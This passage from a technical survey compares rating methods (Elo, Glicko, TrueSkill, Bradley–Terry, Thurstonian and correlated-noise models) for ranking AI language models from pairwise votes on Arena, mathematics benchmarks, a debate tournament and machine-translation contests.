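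TrueSkill's draw margin implies a stronger link between ties and equal skill. If evenly matched models tie 35 percent of the time, the formula predicts ties 33 percent of the time at a gap of 100 Elo points, 27 percent at 200 and 20 percent at 300. A relative fall of 11 percent in the tie rate corresponds to a gap of only about 140 points, and the largest gaps among 55 models were probably wider than that.

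A tie on an easy question may therefore mean only that both models could answer it. If so, counting it as half a win for each pulls their ratings too close together. Bakshi and colleagues also found that some kinds of pairs tie more often than others. Ties made up 44 percent of votes between versions of the same model and 35 percent of votes between unrelated models, and the pattern was much the same for models with close ratings. Because of these differences, discarding ties could change the ranking of a model that is often compared with other versions of itself.

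The draws study shows that these online systems gave ties too much weight when predicting the next vote, not that ties contain no information about skill. Modelling ties separately is a less drastic remedy than ignoring them. When Bakshi and colleagues let related models have their own tie rates and win odds, the tie rates produced nearly all of the improvement in predicting new votes.

### Glicko and Bradley–Terry on uneven data

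Daynauth and colleagues compared the rankings themselves. Their Arena data had 244,978 match-ups among 57 models, ranging from 954 to 30,416 per model. They also used SLAM, the small, balanced dataset from their shuffling tests, for contrast. They didn't test TrueSkill, so Glicko was the only system they tested that represents each model's rating as a Gaussian distribution.

| Measure | Elo | Glicko | Bradley–Terry |
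|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Bradley–Terry, Arena | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with Bradley–Terry, SLAM | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Triples kept in order, Arena | 68.2% | 56.5% | 77.3% |
| F1 score, Arena | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| F1 score, SLAM | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare each model's place in two rankings. Among 11 models, 0.99 means that one pair of neighbours swapped places. Among 57 models, 0.94 means a typical difference of nearly six places, and 0.81 means ten. A triple is three models, A, B and C, where A beat B in most of their votes and B beat C in most of theirs. A ranking keeps the triple if it lists them in that order. The F1 score compares the number of wins predicted from the ratings on held-out votes with the actual number, and a perfect match scores 1.

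Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes because its rating deviation keeps new models with few votes from ranking too high. Their main example is GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Its F1 score was 0.82 under Bradley–Terry and 0.96 under Glicko, and they conclude that Bradley–Terry overestimated its strength.

Glicko and Bradley–Terry both use the logistic curve, so the error curve cannot explain why they disagree. The rating deviation cannot explain much of the disagreement either. Even for the model with 954 match-ups, a batch fit has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, compared with Glicko's usual starting deviation of 350. The starting belief therefore has a weight of about (11/350)², or 0.1 percent, and would lower a rating 200 points above the starting value by 0.2 points, far too little to move a model ten places. GPT-4-Turbo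 had more than 16,000 decisive votes, so its starting belief mattered even less.

Vote order is a more likely cause. Glicko goes through the votes once and doesn't revisit a result when later votes improve its estimate of the opponent's rating. The paper's version never increases the rating deviation, so its updates keep shrinking and early errors persist. Elo's K is constant, so later votes gradually erase early errors, which might be why Elo ended up closer to the batch fit on Arena. Shuffling the votes before running Glicko would test this explanation.

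Ties are another possible explanation. The paper's Bradley–Terry likelihood includes only wins and losses, while its Elo and Glicko formulas give each side half a point for a tie. This difference could also explain GPT-4-Turbo's low score. A Bradley–Terry fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins on the votes used in the fit, so it can't overestimate a model's total on those votes. The F1 formula, however, multiplies the predicted win probability by all of a model's battles, including ties. If 30 percent of GPT-4-Turbo's battles were ties, multiplying its 75.5 percent share of decisive votes by all its battles would predict about 17,600 wins instead of 12,288, giving an F1 score of 0.82. This matches the reported figure, which suggests that ties may be the cause, but the same calculation with half-points gives about 0.87, well below the Elo and Glicko scores.

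The scores in the table don't strongly support Glicko. On Arena it kept fewer triples in order than Elo or Bradley–Terry, and Elo, which Daynauth and colleagues reject as unstable, had a higher F1 score than Glicko. Their argument about new models holds for a leaderboard that lists them after a few dozen votes, but Arena lists them only after at least 1,000. Adding Glicko's prior to a batch Bradley–Terry fit would limit new models' ratings in the same way without making the result depend on vote order.

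### Equal accuracy, different order

Two rating systems can predict votes almost equally well and still rank close models differently, because swapping close models barely changes the predictions. Near even odds, an error of δ logits in a rating gap adds about δ²/8 to the log loss of a vote. Bakshi and colleagues use the same approximation to explain why correcting the odds between related models improves the loss so little.

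If a system swaps the ratings of two models that are truly 10 Elo points apart, each prediction against a third model is off by 10 points, or 0.058 logits, which adds about 0.0004 to the loss on each of those votes. In the records of Tang, Wang and Jin, about 3 percent of battles involve at least one of two average models, so the average loss over all votes rises by roughly 0.00001, too little to show in a table with four decimals. For two models as close as o3 and ChatGPT-4o in LMArena's sample, the increase would be about 0.0000002.

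Elo's loss on Arena was 0.0005 higher than Glicko's. By the same formula, if Glicko's ratings were perfect, errors of about 11 points in Elo's rating gaps would account for the whole difference. Errors that large would reorder many neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard.

Accuracy is even less sensitive than log loss. In the draws study, Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley–Terry predicted a draw whenever the two models' chances of winning were within a set margin of each other. The smallest margin tried was 5 percentage points, which covers any two models within 17 Elo points of each other, so swapping them would not change any prediction about their direct battles.

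In simulations by Tang, Wang and Jin, systems that predicted better also ranked players better, as measured by the number of pairs they put in the wrong order. That count covers every pair among 100 or 1,000 players, so a few swaps between neighbours barely change it. On real votes, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a very small, deliberately chosen share of the data could change the Bradley–Terry order of the top models.

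### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have fitted both a batch Bradley–Terry model and a batch Gaussian model to the same Arena votes and reported which models changed rank. The closest is *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models build interactive data dashboards. It ranks eight models using 3,325 preferences on 120 tasks, judged by an AI instead of human voters. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one did not change the order, and neither did ranking the models by average win rate.

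This test isolates the effect of the curve, but it is an easy one. Eight models form 28 pairs, so each pair met about 119 times on average. If the comparisons were spread fairly evenly, we would expect agreement, as with the university votes. Arena has many more models, closer ratings and much less even pairings. In *DashArena*, the choice of tasks had more effect than the curve, since giving every topic equal weight swapped DeepSeek and Gemini.

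The same test would be easy to run on Arena, because the log of 1.8 million votes is public and LMArena has published its Bradley–Terry code. One would fit the votes once with each curve, keeping the same treatment of ties, the same weights and no priors. One would then resample the votes many times, refit both models to each sample, and count how often the two curves give different orders for each pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, and how often the same curve gives different orders in different samples. If differences between curves were much rarer than differences between samples, the choice of curve would matter less than random variation in the votes.

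Further fits could then add a draw margin, a Gaussian prior, a single online pass and the conservative score one at a time, so that each change in the ranking had a known cause. A learned curve like Yamasaki's could also be tested alongside the logistic and normal curves. The best way to find which curve matches how people vote would be to compare all three on held-out votes from lopsided pairings, where their predictions differ most.

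## Gaussian models with correlated performance

Standard TrueSkill assumes that every AI model has the same amount of performance noise and that the noise of any two models is independent. The normal-curve fits in the earlier sections made the same assumptions. Thurstone's general model drops both, so some competitors can be more erratic than others and two competitors' performances can rise and fall together.

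Many models on Arena are likely to have correlated performance, because companies release dated versions of one model and several sizes of each generation. Part of the noise in a vote comes from the prompt, and two versions of a model will tend to do well or badly on the same prompts.

### How correlation changes the win probability

Let model i's performance in one vote be sᵢ + eᵢ, where sᵢ is its skill and eᵢ is normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between eᵢ and eⱼ. The difference between the two performances then has mean sᵢ − sⱼ and variance

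σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Model i wins when this difference is positive, so

P(i beats j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/(σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

When ρ is zero, this is the formula for independent performances. As ρ rises, more of the noise is common to both models and cancels out of the difference. The denominator shrinks, so the more skilled model, already the favourite when ρ is zero, becomes more likely to win the vote with the same lead in skill. With σ at 200 Elo points, a 45-point lead means a 56.3 percent chance of winning if the performances are independent, 58.9 percent if ρ is 0.5, and 69.3 percent if ρ is 0.9.

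The economist Gérard Debreu described a similar effect in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. The choice between either recording and a different kind of music depends more on the listener's taste.

Bakshi and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier, k, on the rating gap. If unrelated models have correlation ρ₀ and a related pair has correlation ρ, then

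k = √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ))

If the correlation differs between pairs of models, the probit of A's win rate against C generally doesn't equal the sum of the probits for A against B and B against C, and one rating per model can't reproduce all three win rates. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one doesn't help, because under either curve the win probability depends only on the rating gap.

### Votes between related models

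To look for this effect, Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of Arena models into four groups before using any votes: versions of one model, sizes within one generation, models from different generations of one lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted

log-odds that i beats j = kᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs and one multiplier for each of the other groups. This is still a logistic curve, so the correlations that they read off the multipliers are approximate.

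In the log of 1.8 million votes, with ties dropped, the log-odds of a win between two versions of a model were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts (95 percent interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier was 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) between two sizes of a model and 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) between models from the same lab. The intervals come from resampling whole model families. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and one of 70 percent to 76 percent.

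If unrelated models have independent performances, these multipliers imply correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. But the performances of unrelated models are probably correlated too, since the models are trained on overlapping data. If that correlation is 0.3, the first three rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a lead of 105 Elo points. The two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of 60.3 percent, or a lead of 73 points. The standard error of the direct win rate is about half a percentage point, so luck in those votes is unlikely to explain the difference. Under the formula above, a correlation of about 0.52 between the two models' performances would explain it if unrelated models are uncorrelated.

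The shape of the error curve is also a poor explanation. Related models tend to have close ratings, so Bakshi and colleagues compared them with unrelated pairs that had a similar spread of rating gaps. They measured the slope of the log-odds from direct matchups on the log-odds implied by shared opponents. The slope was between 0.98 and 1.00 for the unrelated pairs, but among related pairs it was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from one lab. A different error curve would have changed the slope for both related and unrelated pairs.

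Another check tested whether timing could explain the multipliers, since Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor soon after launch. Giving every model a separate rating for each week left the multipliers almost unchanged, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

The treatment of ties makes more difference:

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
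|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Separate outcome, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Separate outcome, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The last row uses the rule that Arena described in 2023, which counts a tie as half a win for each model. This hides roughly half of the effect for versions and sizes, because related models tie more often and each tie pulls the result towards even. Near even odds, the rule shrinks the log-odds by the share of votes that are ties. Versions tie in 44 percent of votes and unrelated models in 35 percent, so the multiplier should fall from 1.37 to about 1.37 × 0.56/0.65, or 1.18, which is close to the fitted value of 1.19.

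A newer set of about 136,000 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they differ clearly from 1, but the set is too small to show that each one does. In these votes, once the similarity of two models' wording was known, their family added almost nothing to the prediction of decisiveness. In the 2024 data, family still helped predict decisiveness after accounting for wording and formatting.

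More direct evidence of correlation comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating and correlated the remainders. The correlation was 0.50 between versions, 0.27 between sizes and 0.33 within one lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. By the formula for k, these correlations imply multipliers of 1.31, 1.08 and 1.13, which are fairly close to Arena's. However, the data include only two pairs of versions, six pairs of sizes and six pairs within one lab.

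It is less clear that multipliers from old votes improve predictions for new models. Bakshi and colleagues took the multipliers from the 2024 log, rated the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models, and predicted the votes between related ones. The corrections reduced log loss on decisive votes by 0.00014 per vote, with an interval from −0.0029 to +0.0017. The test was inconclusive, partly because it had little chance of detecting such a small effect. Related models in these data are about half a logit apart, and making the odds 10 percent steeper at that distance changes a predicted win rate by about one percentage point and log loss by about 0.0003.

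The old multipliers also seem to have been too large for the new models. The best single multiplier for related pairs in the 2025 data was 1.11, and resampling whole labs gave an interval that included 1. Direct comparison is therefore the better way to find out whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions were enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 percentage points. Plain Bradley–Terry estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes were used.

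### What the correction does to the ranking

Correlation can cause a rank reversal even though it never changes the favourite in any pair. Suppose model A is 10 Elo points better than B, and B is 100 points better than C, an older version of B. With a multiplier of 1.37 for B against C and 1,000 votes on each pair, we would expect these results:

| Pairing | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 514–486 |
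| A against C | 653–347 |
| B against C | 688–312 |

A beats both others, but B has 1,174 wins in total and A has 1,167. Bradley–Terry ranks by total wins when the pairings are even, so it puts B first. B gains from beating a weak relative unusually often. Xing shows that this kind of reversal can occur whenever the multipliers differ between pairs, whatever the cause.

On a real leaderboard, B meets many other opponents. Near even odds, its Bradley–Terry rating is too high by roughly

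(share of votes against C) × (k − 1) × (gap between B and C)

If C accounts for a tenth of B's votes, this is 0.10 × 0.37 × 100, or nearly 4 Elo points. If ties count as half-wins, it is about 2 points.

Bakshi and colleagues found changes of about this size in the 2024 log, at most 8 Elo points and three places. Their correction leaves the multiplier at 1 for votes between unrelated models, which made up about 89 percent of the total, so the ranking hardly changed.

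No two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places. Judging by the formula, this is probably because Bradley–Terry rates the better of two related models slightly too high and the worse one slightly too low, which widens the gap between them. If B and C each have a tenth of their votes against the other, Bradley–Terry turns a 100-point gap between them into one of about 107. Correcting this narrows the gap but doesn't reverse their order.

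The correction based on how similarly two models write applied to every pair, related or not, and moved ratings by up to 21 points in the 2025 data. The models that moved most were generally those whose answers were unlike other models' answers. Such a model has a multiplier below 1 against nearly all its opponents, so its results look closer to even than its skill would justify. If its multiplier were 0.9 throughout and its plain rating were 200 points above its opponents' average, the correction would add about 22 points. Changes of this size could reorder many neighbouring models, but they depend on a similarity measure that Bakshi and colleagues developed on the same data.

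### A covariance estimated from the votes

Bakshi and colleagues decided in advance which models were related. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, instead estimated the relationships from the votes themselves. They used 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 models and gave the performances a covariance matrix, which records how much each model varies and how much each pair varies together. To limit the number of parameters, they built the matrix as

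Σ = D + ΛΛᵀ

D gives each model its own independent noise. Each row of Λ places one model on up to three hidden factors, and models in similar positions have correlated performances. The variance of the difference between models i and j is then

sᵢⱼ = dᵢ + dⱼ + |λᵢ − λⱼ|²

where dᵢ is the independent variance of model i and λᵢ is its row of Λ. Two models with similar rows have a smaller sᵢⱼ, so a given gap between them produces a more decisive vote.

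Ameli and colleagues call these models Thurstonian, but they do not use Thurstone's normal curve. They divide the rating gap by √sᵢⱼ and put the result through the logistic curve:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)/√sᵢⱼ))

Their versions with ties also use logistic formulas. The study therefore says nothing about what happens when the normal curve replaces the logistic one.

It compares 30 configurations with 129 to 3,225 parameters. Six are Bradley–Terry models, which either count ties as half-wins or ignore them. The other 24 give ties their own probability, using extensions of the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. Each type of model is tested without a covariance matrix, with D alone, and with D and three factors.

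All 30 configurations produced similar rankings, and the lowest Kendall's tau between any two was 0.96. With 129 models, about 2 percent of pairs, or 165 out of 8,256, were in a different order in those two rankings. In a chart of 12 of the configurations, the top models kept stable positions and the order varied more lower down.

Ameli and colleagues grouped the rankings by similarity to find the source of these differences. The rankings split first by whether the configuration had a covariance matrix, and then by whether the matrix had factors. The treatment of ties mattered less. The first split doesn't show that correlation matters, because the configurations with D alone have no correlated performances. They only let some models be more erratic than others, which was enough to separate their rankings from those of configurations without a covariance matrix.

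There is also little evidence that the covariance matrix made the rankings more accurate. In the Bradley–Terry configurations that count ties as half-wins, adding D and three factors raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645 and cut the typical error in a pair's predicted wins from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting. On a held-out tenth of the data, the error fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, and another measure of fit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, got slightly worse, so most of the improvement on the fitted votes was probably overfitting.

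Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own implementation of the three-factor model. It improved log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote overall and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of models that had not been matched in its training data. The votes alone were not enough to identify related pairs reliably. With family relationships added, the three-factor model predicted random held-out votes in the 2024 log about as well as the team's much smaller model.

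Bakshi and colleagues add a few multipliers for models known to be related and keep the noise the same for all models, while Ameli and colleagues let hundreds of parameters vary. The larger ranking changes in Ameli and colleagues' study could reflect real differences in how erratic the models are, or the extra parameters could be fitting chance variation in the data.

### What pairwise votes cannot identify

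Even unlimited votes would not fully solve this problem. A pair's win rate determines only the ratio of the rating gap to the spread of the difference in performance. A 60 percent win rate could come from a small gap between two models with highly correlated performances or from a larger gap between two independent ones.

With three models, there are three win rates and four unknowns (two rating gaps plus three spreads, one per pair, minus one because the overall scale is arbitrary). With fifty models, there are 1,225 win rates and 1,273 unknowns.

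Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and A beats C 69.4 percent of the time. Under the normal curve, these two descriptions predict exactly the same results:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | Same as between B and C | Twice that between B and C |
| Correlation of A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of B and C | 0 | 0.75 |
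| Correlation of A and C | 0 | 0.44 |

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the correlated normal model with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of ratings and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities, even after fixing the arbitrary scale and starting point. The clearest example is a field of equally good items, where every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

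This result conflicts with the claim by Ameli and colleagues that the variances of the differences, sᵢⱼ, are unique and identifiable, although they acknowledge that many covariance matrices give the same predictions. Their proof shows which covariance matrices share a given set of variances, but not that votes determine those variances, because the predictions depend only on (μᵢ − μⱼ)/√sᵢⱼ. Limiting the matrix to three factors may still single out one best fit, but that fit depends partly on the choice of three factors.

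The order of the AI models is easier to determine than the gaps between their ratings. Under these Gaussian models, the higher-rated of two AI models wins most of the direct votes between them, so enough of those votes settle which ranks higher, whatever the correlations. But Ameli and colleagues had votes for only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. The order of the other pairs has to be inferred from chains of results through other AI models, and that inference depends on the spreads. In the earlier example, where A and B were compared only through M and W, the choice of curve decided which ranked higher. If the spreads can vary freely, either order of A and B fits the votes perfectly under both curves.

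Xing reaches the same limit by considering voters' limited attention. If voters barely examine two answers, the vote will be close to even, even if one answer is much better. A multiplier for attention takes the same place in the formula as k, so we can estimate only the multiplier times the gap from the votes. Bakshi and colleagues point out that attention alone would make pairs that are hard to tell apart look less decisive, whereas related models on Arena look more decisive. This favours correlation over attention as an explanation for their result, although differences between voters could also produce the pattern.

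One way around the limit is to use outside information. Bakshi and colleagues fixed the groups of related models before looking at the votes, so they had only three multipliers to estimate. Even these are relative to unrelated pairs, so the correlation between versions could be 0.47 or 0.63.

Another way is to ask voters for the best of three answers. Suppose A, B and C are equally good on average, and B and C are near-copies. Votes between any two still split evenly, but A wins about half of the three-way votes, while B and C share the other half. If all three were independent and equally variable, each would win a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine both the ratings and the covariances, except for the scale and starting point, which are arbitrary.

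They also tested this on simulated preferences. When the items were uncorrelated, a normal model fitted to pairwise choices still estimated nonzero correlations. In a harder task, the models were given a simulated person's ranking of four items and predicted that person's choice between two others. When the items had equal average ratings and strong correlations, the pairwise fit was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and the best-of-three fit was right 79 percent of the time.

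Ordinary Arena votes compare two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues ran a test that included sets of three. Four language models acted as judges and made 138,400 choices from two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. Some sets contained two related models and an outsider. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models. The outsider's odds against the model that stayed in both sets were about 10 percent higher when that model's relative was present, as correlation predicts.

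In comparisons of choices within each prompt, the increase was only about 3 percent, and its interval included zero. Much of the correlation may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts. This still counts as correlated performance for a leaderboard that averages over prompts.

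## TrueSkill and Bradley–Terry on benchmarks and tournaments

The Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues used covered fewer than half of the possible pairs of AI models. A benchmark with right and wrong answers has no such gaps, because every model can answer every question. A round-robin tournament also has no gaps, because it compares every pair of models equally often. With complete data like these, the results of Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill can differ much less.

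### Four mathematics benchmarks

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on four sets of 30 competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. Twenty reasoning models answered every problem 80 times with random sampling, so a model could get the same problem right on one trial and wrong on another.

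Ratings are computed from matches, so the study treated two models' answers to the same problem on the same trial as a match. A model wins if its answer is right and the other model's is wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, they tie. Each pair of models has 2,400 matches on each benchmark.

The study's plain Bradley–Terry fit and its TrueSkill program both ignore ties. A third method, Davidson's extension of Bradley–Terry, gives ties their own probability. The study's 72 methods do not include a batch fit of Thurstone's model, so this comparison uses TrueSkill as the Gaussian model instead. The study set TrueSkill's drift parameter to a twenty-fifth of the usual default, which makes match order matter much less.

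Hariri and colleagues took mean accuracy over all 80 trials as the reference ranking. With all the trials included, the methods compare as follows:

| Benchmark | TrueSkill and plain Bradley–Terry | Do they match the accuracy ranking? | Does Davidson's version match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Same order | No | Yes |
| AIME 2025 | Different orders | No | Yes |
| HMMT 2025 | Same order | Yes | Yes |
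| BrUMO 2025 | Same order | No | Yes |

(For AIME 2024 and BrUMO 2025, "same order" is an inference. The two methods' average agreement with all the others is identical to four decimals, and so is its spread.)

On AIME 2024 and BrUMO 2025, the treatment of ties changed the order of the models, but switching to TrueSkill did not. Versions of Elo and Glicko that ignored ties also gave the same order as TrueSkill, so neither the choice between a logistic and a Gaussian curve nor the use of online updates made a difference. The rankings generally differed little from the accuracy ranking. On AIME 2024, the median Kendall's tau between the other methods and the accuracy ranking was 0.989, equivalent to one swapped pair out of 190.

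AIME 2025 is the exception, but it is weak evidence about the curve. The Elo and Glicko versions that ignored ties use the logistic curve, yet they also differed from the plain Bradley–Terry fit there. So did a Bayesian fit of the Bradley–Terry model, which adds a prior and estimates the ratings by random sampling. Some AI models scored so closely on this benchmark that almost any change of method can reorder them. Phi-4-reasoning answered 59.9 percent of the problems correctly and gpt-oss-20b, on its low reasoning setting, 59.8 percent, a difference of two or three answers in 2,400.

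The study also ranked the models using one trial per problem, repeating this for each of the 80 trials. Across all 120 problems in the four benchmarks, the single-trial accuracy rankings had an average tau of 0.865 with the full accuracy ranking, so about 13 of the 190 model pairs were reversed. Plain Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill each had an average tau between 0.807 and 0.860, or about 13 to 18 reversed pairs. Using one answer per problem instead of 80 therefore changed the ranking far more than switching rating systems usually did with all the trials.

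### Why complete data leave less room for disagreement

If ties count as half-wins, the error curve cannot change the order on a benchmark like these. Let Rᵢ be 1 if model i answers a problem correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Its score against model j on that trial is then ½ + (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/2, which equals 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Averaging over all problems and trials gives

Pᵢⱼ = ½ + (pᵢ − pⱼ)/2

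where p is a model's accuracy. The more accurate of two models therefore has the better score against every opponent.

Suppose i is more accurate than j, but a fit gives j the higher rating. Now exchange the two ratings. For each third model k, the log-likelihood changes by

n · (Pᵢₖ − Pⱼₖ) · [g(θⱼ − θₖ) − g(θᵢ − θₖ)]

Here n is the number of matches per pair, and g(x) is the log-odds of winning at a rating gap of x under the error curve. Both brackets are positive, so swapping the ratings of i and j improves the fit, and their direct matches improve it further. The original ratings therefore cannot have been the best ones. This argument works for any increasing, symmetric curve, so batch fits of the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models must both reproduce the accuracy ranking.

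The argument needs two conditions that Arena's votes do not meet. Some Arena pairs have far more votes than others, and a model can do better than its rival against weak opponents but worse against strong ones. The earlier example of C and D, where the curves disagreed even though every pair had 1,000 votes, failed the second condition. Arena's models also face different prompts in different battles, while a benchmark gives every model the same problems. (The 80 trials still cover only 30 problems per benchmark, and another 30 might rank the models differently.)

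Ignoring ties removes the guarantee, because some pairs tie more often than others and are left with fewer matches. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with three models and eight questions:

| Number of questions | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong |

X answers six questions correctly, Y five and Z two. Without ties, X beats Y 3–2 and Z 6–2, while Y beats Z 3–0. Bradley–Terry puts Y first, about 5 Elo points ahead of X, although X is more accurate and won their direct matches. Y gains because it never lost to Z, and leaving out their five ties makes that record look more impressive.

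A normal-curve fit to the same wins and losses also puts Y first, by about 12 points. Counting ties as half-wins puts X first under both curves. Asking more questions would leave each fit unchanged if the results came in the same proportions, because every count would be multiplied by the same number.

### A debate tournament that chose TrueSkill

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) presents a public benchmark that ranks models mainly with TrueSkill. Two AI models debate a question from an existing test. One defends the official answer, and the other proposes a different answer and argues for it. A judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiment, picks the winner without knowing which answer is official.

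Eleven models debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping roles the second time, for 100 debates per pair and 5,500 in total.

Cao and Zhao give two main reasons for choosing TrueSkill. It can rank models from an incomplete set of matches, which matters when new models keep arriving, and it changed the existing ratings less when they added a twelfth model. The newcomer was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the test questions. These are some of the ratings before and after:

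| Model | Bradley–Terry before | Bradley–Terry after | TrueSkill before | TrueSkill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1963 | 1981 | 492.0 | 489.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1881 | 1904 | 468.1 | 468.2 |
| Mistral Large | 1731 | 1755 | 447.8 | 447.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1243 | 1271 | 326.3 | 326.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1015 | 1039 | 281.7 | 281.8 |
| Newcomer | – | 1244 | – | 315.2 |

DeepSeek V3 moved 18 points under Bradley–Terry and 2.6 under TrueSkill, but most of that difference comes from the scales. The original ratings span 948 points from first place to last under Bradley–Terry and 210 under TrueSkill, so DeepSeek moved 1.9 percent of the range under Bradley–Terry and 1.2 percent under TrueSkill.

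The rest of TrueSkill's advantage comes from where each scale puts its zero. The Bradley–Terry ratings average 1500 both before and after the newcomer joined. The newcomer's rating is 256 points below that average, so the other eleven had to rise by an average of 23 points to compensate. This shift doesn't change any prediction or the ranking.

DeepSeek's rating was more stable under Bradley–Terry than under TrueSkill. Relative to the average of the original eleven models, it fell by 5.5 points under Bradley–Terry, or 0.6 percent of the range, and by 1.2 percent of the range under TrueSkill. Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which needs no recentring, shrank by 6 percent under Bradley–Terry, from 82 to 77 points, and by 11 percent under TrueSkill, from 23.9 to 21.2.

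These movements are small under both systems. The published Bradley–Terry ratings reproduce the models' win totals if 400 points equal one logit, so their 948-point range is equivalent to about 412 Elo points. With this conversion, DeepSeek's relative fall was about 2.4 Elo points under Bradley–Terry, compared with about 5 under TrueSkill.

TrueSkill's prior anchors the rating scale by starting every new model at μ = 25, whatever its strength. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard can anchor its scale by fixing the rating of one reference model, or the average of several. TrueSkill's prior also keeps ratings based on few matches closer to 25, but after 200 debates against well-matched opponents it would supply only about half a percent of the information about a model's skill.

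Neither effect improved the ranking. Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill put the original eleven models in the same order, which is also the order of their total wins. Both kept that order when the newcomer joined and placed the newcomer tenth, just below the original Llama 3.1 8B.

Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill space the ratings differently. DeepSeek won 41 more debates than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet won 82 more than Mistral Large. Bradley–Terry gives rating gaps of 82 and 150 points, roughly in proportion to those margins. TrueSkill gives gaps of 23.9 and 20.3 points, so the first is larger. The normal curve stretches gaps of this size by only a few percent, so the order in which TrueSkill processed the debates is a more likely cause. Cao and Zhao reject Elo partly because it depends on match order. Standard TrueSkill has the same weakness, though their low drift setting of 0.01 reduces it.

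Small rating changes are useful to people who want to quote a score from last month, but they are poor evidence of accuracy, because a system that ignored every new result would never change a rating. One could test the claim about incomplete tournaments by hiding some of the 5,500 debates, fitting both systems to the rest, and comparing how well they predict the hidden results and recover the full order. Cao and Zhao's comparison of ratings before and after one addition tests neither prediction nor recovery of the full order.

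### TrueSkill in machine-translation evaluation

Researchers used TrueSkill to rank language systems a decade before these debates. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) held an annual contest in which people compared competing systems' translations. Bojar, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2013) reported 143 entries in ten translation tasks that year. Judges saw a source sentence, a reference translation and translations from five systems. They ranked the five systems' translations from best to worst, with ties allowed, and each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons.

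The official 2013 ranking used Expected Wins, which averages the share of non-tied comparisons that a system won against each opponent. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared it with TrueSkill and with a model by Hopkins and May, which also assumes Gaussian noise and a margin for ties. They trained each method on between 400 and 6,400 comparisons and tested how well it predicted wins, losses and ties in 2,000 others.

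The percentages of correct predictions, with training data from researchers only, were:

| Training comparisons | Expected Wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| 1,600 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| 6,400 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.7 |

Always predicting the most frequent judgment for each pair gives the highest possible score, 52.5 percent. TrueSkill led Expected Wins by 2.4 percentage points with 400 comparisons and by 0.2 with 6,400. The Hopkins and May model assigned more probability to the actual judgments than TrueSkill did on the researchers' data.

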